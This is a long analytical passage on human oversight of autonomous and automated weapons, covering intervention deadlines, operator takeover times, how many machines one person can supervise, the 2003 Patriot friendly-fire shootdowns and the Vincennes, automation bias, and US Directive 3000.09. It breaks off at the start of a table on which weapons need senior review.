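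Devitt answers that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to a few functions whose behaviour people can plan for. This is convincing for some of her examples, such as a robot that searches a tunnel for trapped miners or a torpedo sent to disable a ship, but much less so for the munition in the wood. A directive could tell the munition to attack nothing if the scene differs from every approved scenario, but the software would first have to detect the difference. She describes a sensor that reports a truck with 95 per cent confidence when the object is a cardboard cut-out, and acknowledges that making software detect when its output is untrustworthy may be intractable.

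A short expiry time avoids part of that problem, because the munition doesn't have to detect what has changed. If the commander last saw the wood at dusk, the authority to attack could end an hour later unless someone renewed it. The families who arrived overnight would then be safe from that munition, though any who arrived within the hour would not. Renewal can fail too. Before the 2017 crash, the Reaper's crew had prepared the right instructions in good time, but the aircraft was still carrying the old ones.

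## The time and attention that an intervention takes

Even an operator with a working link and a good stop control can intervene too late. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and send a command, and the machine then needs time to respond. The intervention is useful only if all of this takes less time than remains before the act becomes irreversible:

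*time to notice + understand + decide + send the command + have it take effect < time left until the act is irreversible*

The deadline is the weapon's point of no return, which usually comes before the impact.

The time saved by speeding up one step of an intervention depends on how long that step takes. If an operator needs ten seconds to notice a problem and the command takes half a second to arrive, a radio that is twice as fast saves a quarter of a second, while an alarm that halves the time to notice saves five seconds.

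### Three illustrative cases

Three invented cases show how much the available time varies. All of them assume a constant speed and a straight path.

Suppose someone fires a rocket at an armoured vehicle from 60 metres away. At 300 metres per second, it arrives in 0.2 seconds, and the vehicle's automatic protection system has to fire before then. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people needed 0.87 seconds on average just to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. That is more than four times as long as the vehicle's crew has, so the crew can only decide beforehand whether to switch the system on.

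In the second case, a ship's radar detects an anti-ship missile 25 kilometres away, also flying at 300 metres per second. It will hit in about 83 seconds. If the ship's interceptor has to launch at least 20 seconds before impact, the crew has 63 seconds to approve the shot. Suppose they need 5 seconds to notice the missile, 20 to understand what it is, 10 to decide and 1 to send the command, 36 seconds in total. They can approve one shot with 27 seconds to spare. If two missiles arrive together and the crew assesses them one after the other, the second approval comes after 72 seconds, which is 9 seconds too late.

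Replacing consent with a veto would protect the ship from the second missile, because the interceptor would launch without waiting for the crew. But the crew would have no more time to judge what the second object is. If that object were an airliner, the interceptor would launch after 63 seconds, and the crew's veto would arrive after 72.

In the third case, a munition dives at its target from 1,000 metres at 50 metres per second and hits it after 20 seconds. If it needs 100 metres to pull out of the dive, an abort has to take effect within 18 seconds. That is enough time for an operator who is watching the video and sees a bus arrive beside the target as the dive begins. If the bus arrives five seconds before impact, the abort has to take effect within three seconds. If the command takes half a second to reach the munition, the operator has two and a half seconds to notice the bus, understand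 the danger and decide.

| Intervention | Rocket (0.2 s) | Anti-ship missile (83 s) | Diving munition (20 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Only in advance, by switching the system on | Possible for one missile, hardly for several | Only before the dive |
| Veto | Impossible | Possible for one missile, hardly for several | Only before the dive |
| Abort | Impossible | Possible after launch if the interceptor can receive commands | Possible for up to 18 seconds |
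| Override | Impossible | Possible before launch, for example to change which missile comes first | Possible early in the dive, towards a harmless spot chosen beforehand |
| Takeover | Impossible | The crew can fire the interceptor themselves, but not steer it by hand | Possible only with manual controls and an operator ready to use them |
| Deactivation | Only in advance; later it prevents only the next shot | Possible before launch, but it leaves the ship exposed | Possible if the operator can make the warhead safe, though the munition still crashes |

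### How quickly drivers take over

The largest body of measurements comes from research on self-driving cars. Some of these cars drive themselves until they reach a situation their software cannot handle, then prompt the driver to take over. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, which reported 520 mean or median takeover times. The studies measured the time from the warning, or from the moment a danger appeared, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Almost all used driving simulators.

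*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports an overall average of 2.72 seconds from this analysis. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest drivers had received a 60-second countdown and probably took longer because they had time.

Drivers take over faster when they have less time. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds before the danger, 2.05 when they had four, 2.69 when they had six and 3.04 when they had seven. Takeover time therefore reflects both how fast people can act and how fast they think they need to. An experiment with a generous deadline may overstate how long they would take in an emergency.

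In the combined studies, drivers were also faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and slower if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. A sound or vibration worked better than a purely visual warning or none. Age had no consistent effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a separate analysis of 51 studies, found that takeover times were 64.7 per cent shorter with warnings and 14.8 per cent shorter with head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road.

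Averages are a poor basis for a deadline because a few people take much longer than the rest. If nine drivers take two seconds and the tenth takes nine, the average is 2.7 seconds, but one driver in ten would miss a three-second limit. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, similarly say that the published means from the 129 studies don't show the much longer times of some individuals, and that collisions happen among these slow responses.

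Results from real cars differ from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. This is less than half the average in the combined studies, but the drivers were probably professional testers who were watching the road and expecting trouble, so the figure is unlikely to apply to an ordinary owner reading a message on a phone.

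### Why a fast takeover can be a poor one

Researchers commonly measure takeover time up to the moment when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way down. This doesn't measure whether the driver did the right thing, so a driver who swerves into the next lane without looking can record a short takeover time.

A driver can also be physically ready to take over before understanding what is happening on the road. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet back on the controls hardly changed from one situation to another, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Understanding the situation takes longer, and the time varies more. Liang and colleagues call it "rush control" when a driver has to act before reaching that understanding. Drivers in this position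 tend to overreact, for instance by braking or steering too hard.

Liang and colleagues propose measuring the *takeover buffer*, which is the time available to take over minus the time the driver takes. A driver who has seven seconds and uses three has a buffer of four seconds. A negative buffer means that the car reached the danger before the driver was ready. A very large buffer can also be a problem, because drivers may treat an early warning as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore want a small positive buffer, and suggest that cars adapt the timing of the warning to the driver and the situation. Nobody yet knows how much time would suit which driver, and nobody has tested their hypothesis about how the buffer affects performance.

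Earlier reviews tried to set a fixed time for drivers to take back control. One considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another thought ten seconds seemed adequate. A carmaker can often provide that time by designing the car to warn the driver earlier or slow down, but a navy cannot slow down an incoming missile. It has to gain time by detecting the missile earlier or making some decisions in advance.

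### From drivers to weapon operators

A driver sees the road directly and responds with movements practised over years, while a drone operator sees the scene through a camera, after a delay, and may have been looking at another drone a moment before. The operator's decision is also harder. A driver has to recognise that a crashed car is blocking the lane, but a weapon operator may have to judge whether the people beside a lorry are civilians. These differences should make operators slower than drivers.

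Training should help operators intervene faster. *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, which is closer to military work than the driving research, found that experienced operators scored 79.25 on a standard test of situation awareness and beginners scored 71.5. Operators also understood their situation better when an alert reached them through two channels instead of one. These results agree with the driving research, so its findings about practice, distraction and alerts probably apply to military operators too.

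The times in seconds are much less transferable. The average of 2.72 seconds is at best a rough guide to how long an intervention takes when the operator is already watching one machine and has an obvious choice to make. Even that operator would probably be slightly too late to save the bus that arrives five seconds before the munition.

A few extra seconds can be of little help when the problem is hard to understand, as it was for the Patriot crews whose system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Puscas put the time they had for a veto at ten seconds, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, put it at about 15. Most of the drivers in the simulator studies would have taken over well within either limit. But the Patriot crews had misleading displays, and they admitted that they lacked training on a very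 complex system.

Software that helps people decide does not necessarily save time either. In its 2015 study of autonomy, the U.S. Air Force's Office of the Chief Scientist reported that people took longer to decide when they had decision aids, and that their accuracy often improved less than the designers had hoped. An operator who receives a recommendation has to assess it as well as the situation. The office accepted that a machine might take over from a person automatically in a few cases, such as when time was very short or lives were in immediate danger, but considered it a fundamental requirement that humans decide on the use of weapons.

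### How many machines one person can supervise

An operator with several machines has to meet the same deadlines with divided attention. A formula first developed for ground robots estimates how many machines one person can handle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting for the operator:

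N = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

N is the number of machines. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can be left alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance, and WT is how long the machine waits for the operator.

Suppose a drone can fly for 300 seconds without help, waits 20 seconds for the operator and then needs 30 seconds of attention. One round takes 350 seconds, of which waiting and attention make up 50. Since 50 goes into 350 seven times, the operator can supervise seven such drones. Without waiting, a round would take 330 seconds, including 30 of attention, so the operator could supervise 11.

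The figure of 11 is unrealistic because 11 drones at 30 seconds each would fill the operator's whole round. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance worsened significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. With seven drones, the operator in the example is busy for 210 of 350 seconds, or 60 per cent.

Cummings and Mitchell stress that seven is still an upper limit, not a forecast. The formula treats the waiting time as fixed, but each additional drone makes a queue more likely and so lengthens the wait. A unit that measured a 20-second wait with four drones could not assume the same wait with seven. The formula also assumes that the machines are identical and work independently. For more varied teams, *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, 2009) presents a method of modelling people and machines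 together.

A greater difficulty for weapons is that the formula uses averages, while every intervention has its own deadline. Suppose two of the seven drones announce attacks at the same moment, each with 30 seconds for a veto, and the operator needs 30 seconds to assess one attack. The second drone will strike before the operator has looked at its target, even though the average workload is acceptable. A unit could avoid this by allowing only one veto countdown to run at a time. It could also require the operator's consent to each attack, so that a busy operator delays attacks instead of letting them through.

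But consent creates more work, because the operator has to deal with every proposal. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe experiments with up to four drones in which operators performed better and understood the situation better with consent than with a veto. Other research with several drones found that performance under consent could fall sharply as the workload grew, and that a veto could work better for scheduling and carrying out tasks. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues nevertheless considered a veto dangerous in command and control, where information is often uncertain. The choice between consent and veto thus affects how many machines a person can supervise and what happens when that person is busy.

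### Problems that nobody had noticed

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula in a simulation with 12 people, most of them military officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four armed drones that were attacking air defences. The drones flew by themselves, but the participants had to change plans when targets or threats moved and to answer questions from a simulated superior. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes and one with 13.

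The researchers divided the participants into four groups of three, with different amounts of help:

- a table of times and targets;
- the same information as a coloured timeline;
- a timeline that also marked busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule;
- a timeline combined with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

The drones waited for different reasons. Participants took 81.5 seconds on average to work out and send a solution after selecting a drone with a problem. A drone that queued behind another waited 35 seconds. When a participant had not noticed that a drone needed help, the average delay was 263.7 seconds. Some drones circled because the participant had forgotten to order an attack, and others flew into danger without anyone redirecting them.

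Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. Noticing the problem, the first step in the time condition, was therefore the step that failed most often. A faster radio or a better stop button would not have helped operators notice sooner that a drone had a problem.

Including the waiting times in the formula cut the estimated number of drones per person by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the kind of help the software gave. The reduction was smallest in the group whose software fired automatically unless vetoed, which suggests that the veto arrangement saved work but did not remove the problem of attention. The group that received recommended schedule changes had particular trouble in the busier session, when its members became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

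Each group had only three people, so one unusually slow participant could have shifted a result considerably. None of the participants had operated real drones, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so the exact times are a poor guide to how long a trained crew would take. The finding that unnoticed problems caused the longest delays is more reliable, because it appeared in both sessions and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in these problems' share of the delay.

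Better displays can shorten these delays. According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, drone operators once had to repeatedly compare readings with the manufacturer's checklist by hand while flying the mission. The researchers gave them a display with orange and red fault indicators, so they could notice a wrong reading without having to remember to check it.

### Twelve missiles

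How many machines a person can supervise depends heavily on which functions the machines perform themselves. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues divide the work into layers: keeping the aircraft stable, navigating it, and managing the mission. An operator who flies a drone by hand has little attention left for the other layers, and even less for a second drone. According to one study they review, a person could fully control two drones if the automation was reliable.

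Cummings and Guerlain examined the opposite extreme in an experiment with simulated Tactical Tomahawk cruise missiles, which flew and navigated by themselves. Forty-two members of the US Navy supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets while also doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues therefore give 12 as the number of missiles that operators could control.

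The experiment did not include 13, 14 or 15 missiles, so the point where performance breaks down could lie anywhere between 12 and 16. The result is still stronger evidence than that of the four-drone simulation, because it came from more people, and from serving sailors. Air traffic controllers show a comparable decline when they handle 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

The number 12 applies to a narrow task, in which the missiles already had targets and needed attention only when plans changed. For armed drones attacking air defences, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report an estimate of five per operator. Another study put the limit at eight for munitions that search an area, but assumed that the munitions would detect targets and divide the work among themselves, which was not yet possible in practice. A commander could not use any of these numbers to determine how many attacks one person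 can properly judge, because the time needed to check a target depends on the target, not the missile.

Current practice in Ukraine is far from one person supervising many machines, since each strike by a small drone still involves several people.

### A hundred robots

The largest field trials of one person supervising many machines took place at US Army urban training sites, as part of DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) used these trials to study whether the workload would become too much for a single swarm commander. The swarm was heterogeneous because it included both ground vehicles and aircraft.

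According to IEEE Spectrum, one person could effectively manage more than 100 vehicles, and commanders were overloaded only 3 per cent of the time in a particularly demanding multi-day exercise. In *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams told Mobility Engineering that the estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. The commanders still completed their missions, often in difficult temperatures and wind.

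This is consistent with the limit of about 12 missiles, because each missile in the Tomahawk experiment could need its own new target. A swarm commander can give one instruction to a whole group and let the machines divide the work. The number of tasks therefore matters more than the number of machines. If 100 robots work as five groups, the commander may have only five plans to follow. The supervision formula is of little use here because it assumes that every machine works alone.

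The trials are strong evidence that one person can direct a large swarm of real vehicles outdoors, but much weaker evidence that this person could stop one of them in time. Completing a mission depends on the group as a whole, so a commander can succeed without noticing every mistake by an individual robot.

The 3 per cent figure is less reassuring when the commander has a deadline. Three per cent of an hour is just under two minutes, and the overload may come all at once. In the illustrative case, the anti-ship missile arrives in 83 seconds and the diving munition in 20, so either attack could begin and end while the commander is overloaded. Overload is most likely when many events happen together, which is when a mistaken attack may be hardest to spot. For a swarm that carries weapons, a commander would need either a second person who watches only the attacks, or weapons that stay locked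 until someone has time to consent.

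## Why operators leave a working override unused

Operators may leave a working stop control unused even when they have enough time to use it, usually because they believe the machine is right. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft within 11 days, killing three aircrew. People had a chance to prevent the loss each time.

### A Tornado on its way home

On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to an air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery shot down the second one. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The jet had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when the battery tracked it. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew,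 who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a friend-or-foe query and got no reply. The rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence, so they launched a missile, which killed the jet's pilot and navigator instantly.

The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), the US Army psychologist who later investigated both accidents, puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, which is closer to the figures that Puscas and Cummings give. The inquiry and Hawley may be timing different intervals, such as the time since detection and since the computer classified the target.

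The length of time matters because waiting could have saved the Tornado. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet once its flight path changed. A crew with a minute could have spent part of it watching the track, but a crew that had only a few seconds and believed a missile was about to hit them had good reason to fire.

US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the mistake to the aircraft's failed transponder, the device that answers friend-or-foe queries. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and its crew.

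### An order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, thinks commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. In Hawley's account, the following happened:

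1. Electromagnetic interference made the Patriot system report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode, which he had forgotten or did not know, so the first available launcher fired.
4. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker. It found no ballistic missile, but it did find White's aircraft.

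Central Command described a more deliberate decision, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also detected a missile and concluded that it was the missile's target. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

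These accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire and whether the operators misread a real aircraft or saw a false track. Hawley's account explains more, because Central Command's summary gave no reason why a jet would look like a much faster missile. In either case, agreement between two batteries of the same kind was weak evidence because both could make the same mistake, like the drones that all misread a glinting puddle.

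People could have stopped this attack by leaving the launchers on standby, taking the batteries out of automatic mode or aborting the interceptor in flight. An Army board decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort after the launch, and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley calls the board's finding hindsight bias, and doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft.

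### Where the faults lay

The computer's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Tighter rules would still have let some mistakes through, because so many friendly aircraft were flying. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units, and estimated that possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. One fatal mistake per million would cause two shootdowns in two million observations. Patriots engaged only nine real ballistic missiles in the same period, so those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of all engagements, even if the classifier was almost never wrong about an aircraft.

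Training discouraged crews from looking for such mistakes by teaching them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their trust had some basis, since Patriots engaged every missile that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles did any damage. But tests before the war had shown that the system sometimes misclassified targets, and Hawley found that this was never included in the crews' training. The Army's own inquiry criticised the training for its "rote drills" and called the Patriot too lethal for crews trained to so limited a standard.

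Procedures were also at fault. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was working almost alone because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so it lacked the wider picture of the airspace. It had not loaded the codes for one of the friend-or-foe signals that all coalition aircraft used. The return procedures for aircraft did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

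Poor interfaces hid facts that people needed. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, but some power failures triggered no cockpit warning, so the crew did not know to follow the procedure for a failed transponder. In the Patriot units, an order that sounded like preparation was in effect an order to fire. Hawley's main complaint about the Patriot's automatic mode is that it is all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement.

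Better training alone might not have saved the Tornado, because a crew that doubted the symbol had little else to check it against. But in Hawley's account of the F/A-18, the tactical director needed only to know which mode his batteries were in.

### Losing the picture and losing the skill

Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, wanted to know how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators can lose situation awareness when a machine does most of the work. Hawley cites considerable evidence that such operators notice problems later and take longer to regain control. In the minute of panic, the crew has to regain that awareness, which takes time that a crew working by hand could spend on the decision itself.

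Operators lose skills over months or years without practice. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing on the shootdowns. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had also reduced the crews' experience and training. It moved people to other jobs before they became fully proficient, so some operators never acquired the skill and would gain little from a refresher course.

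Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in practice, a fully automated one. He warned of such problems in a 1992 working paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in 2003. Hawley is reporting praise for his own work, and he admits that researchers in his field can predict the kinds of error far better than their number or timing. Still, a warning written 11 years before the accidents is stronger evidence than an explanation devised afterwards.

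### Correct data, wrong reading

Leaving more of the work to people can also be dangerous. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes had largely correct data but misread it, mistaking a climbing Iranian airliner for a descending attacker. They also believed that the slow-moving airliner was flying at the speed of a fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The crew fired two missiles, destroying the aircraft nine miles away and killing all 290 people on board.

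Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that the Navy's investigation blamed the operators, not the ship's Aegis system. But the interface may have misled them. *The Vicennes incident* examines whether the airliner and another aircraft had swapped track numbers, the labels the computer assigns to aircraft. If so, an officer who asked for the airliner's altitude under the wrong number would have received accurate data about a different aircraft. The Pentagon later announced that it would change the displays and introduce psychological tests for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

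*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contributed to both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents. If that is right, a crew that accepts a wrong label and a crew that misreads a correct number are less different than they seem, because both depend on a screen that somebody designed.

The crew's error was not inevitable, however. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, which is not a neutral source, reports that the crew of a nearby American ship, the USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged it non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired.

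People can make the same kind of mistake with hardly any automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls authorising his platoon to fire during a 2009 battle in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position, but the fire hit the wrong place and wounded two American Rangers. He still wants people to make such decisions in ground combat because he thinks software cannot judge intent and context, but he accepts that software might have helped him by flagging contradictions in the reports.

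Ships' crews also continue to misidentify aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea as it returned to its carrier. Both aviators ejected and survived. Another missile missed a second jet by about 100 feet. The Navy found several systemic failings, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

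### How experience with AI affects trust

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often people trust machines too much, because investigators don't study uneventful days as closely. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured it in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants first had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile on their own. Some then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also asked participants about their knowledge and experience of AI.

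People with the least experience were slightly inclined to reject the AI's advice. Those with a little experience were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

If the same is true of soldiers, a short course on a new system could make them more likely to accept its mistakes. The Patriot crews of 2003 fit this description fairly well, since they had mastered the drills without learning when the system failed. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and their experience was with AI in general, not with a weapon they used every day. Horowitz and Kahn also could not assign experience at random, so the more experienced participants may have differed in other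 ways, such as education.

Trials with soldiers are closer to the real task, though less controlled. The Army prepared a Patriot unit during 2005 and 2006 to test new software meant to correct faults seen in the Iraq war. According to Hawley, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. He also observed that the unit's training had fallen short of its goals, so the test is a better measure of poorly trained crews than of the new software.

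Thorough training does not remove the bias either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nominally supervising an automated system tends to be blamed for events they could hardly control. In her comparison, the operator protects the technology's reputation much as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling in a crash.

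The reprimand that the Army board recommended for the tactical director fits her argument well, if Hawley is right that the officer gave a reasonable order and the system's design turned it into a launch. *Machine Failing* gives another example, in which the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

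Official requirements can make operators more likely to leave a working override unused. Hawley writes that the US military has long required "positive human control" of automated air defences without clearly defining it, and that developers and users claim to meet the requirement even when they provide little more than "a warm body" at the controls. That person can be formally responsible for the system without being able to judge what it is doing.

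The record on punishment fits her argument less well. Central Command announced no discipline for either Patriot shootdown. After the Vincennes, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) directed the withdrawal of an administrative censure. The argument is also weaker where operators had good information and real control. The Vincennes officers probably had more of both than the tactical director did, so blaming the system alone would excuse them too easily.

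Blame affects careers and also influences what an organisation repairs. If the Army had considered only the tactical director's mistake, it would have had no reason to change what "ready" meant in automatic mode.

### Making intervention more likely

Some direct evidence supports training on failures. Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school built a trial course in which soldiers from a working Patriot unit practised with expert instructors. It aimed to teach them to think critically about a situation instead of repeating drills. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley calls the results positive but gives no figures, and he was judging his own team's course. The Army let units acquire the equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method.

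Since the accidents, Patriot courses have included similar incidents and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the old mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Rehearsing the failures of 2003 may therefore prepare crews only for those failures. The Defense Science Board had recommended scenarios that included events the crews had not been briefed on.

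Engineers later gave the Patriot a forced check called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator's consent for each engagement. It replaced the improvised practice of keeping launchers on standby. On Hawley's account, Weapon Safe would probably have saved the F/A-18, because the tactical director never meant to fire. It would have done little for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew believed the symbol they saw and chose to launch, and being asked for consent would not have made them doubt it.

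After the second shootdown, the Air Force imposed a stricter check by requiring Patriot crews to get its specific approval for every shot, even in self-defence. The crews shot down no more friendly aircraft, but they also fired no more missiles at all in that war. By luck, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, which often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission. Hawley himself accepts that crews need a highly automatic mode against a large salvo.

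The case for displays that show uncertainty rests more on reasoning than on trials. Pilling lists such displays among the issues designers should consider, which is not evidence that they work. A note beside the Tornado's symbol, saying that a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder could look the same, might have helped by giving the operators a reason to wait. The computer would then probably have corrected itself. But if the note appeared beside every track, crews would soon ignore it, as F-16 pilots ignored their early ground warnings.

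Giving each operator fewer machines has better experimental support, including the Tomahawk trials with Navy sailors. It would not have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, because they were operating a single battery. The Army concluded that two people in a van could no longer run engagements by themselves, and in the 2006 trial it tested a larger command post with more people. The post had to give its staff a fuller picture without slowing their decisions, but the unit's weak training made it hard to tell whether it did.

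Some fixes do not depend on the operator's judgement. A senior British commander recommended that cockpits have a warning for every kind of transponder failure, and that crews confirm with controllers after each take-off that their transponder was working. Either measure could have alerted the Tornado's crew to the fault before they came within range of the battery. These measures would not have helped White if the Patriots were tracking a missile that did not exist.

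## What directives, draft law and treaty talks require

The US Army gave the Patriot its forced consent check only after the shootdowns of 2003. General rules on human control apply earlier, before a military builds or uses a weapon. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It is Pentagon policy and not a statute, so the department can revise it without Congress.

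### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 took effect in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must also have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. If the weapon uses AI, the department must be able to disengage or deactivate it when it shows unintended behaviour.

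Testing and training must also give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attack within the time, area and other conditions its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

Suppose a commander sends a munition to search a valley for 30 minutes. If it has found nothing by then, the directive allows it to request more time from an operator over a radio link. Without a link, it must end the search, for instance by disarming. But if the munition misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier after ten minutes, it is still within its time and area limits, and nothing in its own measurements would trigger a stop. The directive deals with that kind of mistake mainly through testing before the weapon enters service.

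The directive requires deactivation procedures but does not specify how long they must remain usable. A switch that the crew can use only until launch would arguably comply.

### Why no person has to approve each attack

Even American officers have misread the directive. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, claimed that Pentagon policy required a human "to authorize the engagement". CSIS called him "simply wrong" about the 2012 version, and the 2023 version has no such requirement either. A Pentagon official made a similar claim in June 2026. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the official as saying that the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

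The directive does not require a person to consent to every attack. It sets out a process for approving autonomous weapons, and a weapon that needed such consent would not be autonomous.

Commanders can instead exercise their judgment earlier. Before development begins, senior reviewers check that the design allows human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". A commander might study a stretch of sea, confirm that no civilian ships are there, set a time limit and launch. The commander has then exercised judgment over the use of force, even though nobody sees the target before the weapon hits it.

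The Pentagon has never clearly defined how much judgment is "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. Michael Horowitz, whom the Pentagon put in charge of the revision in 2022, told NOTUS that his team drafted the document to be adaptable to new technologies. Because the wording is vague, the central requirement is also hard to violate. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons. This criticism applies more strongly to the phrase "appropriate levels" than to the testing and review duties, which are fairly specific.

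### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed it and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second approval, they also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming is also a form of intervention, but it usually helps only from the next mission onwards.

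The Department of Defense exempts several kinds of weapon from this review. The table shows how the department's rules apply to some typical cases, assuming no earlier approval covers them.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
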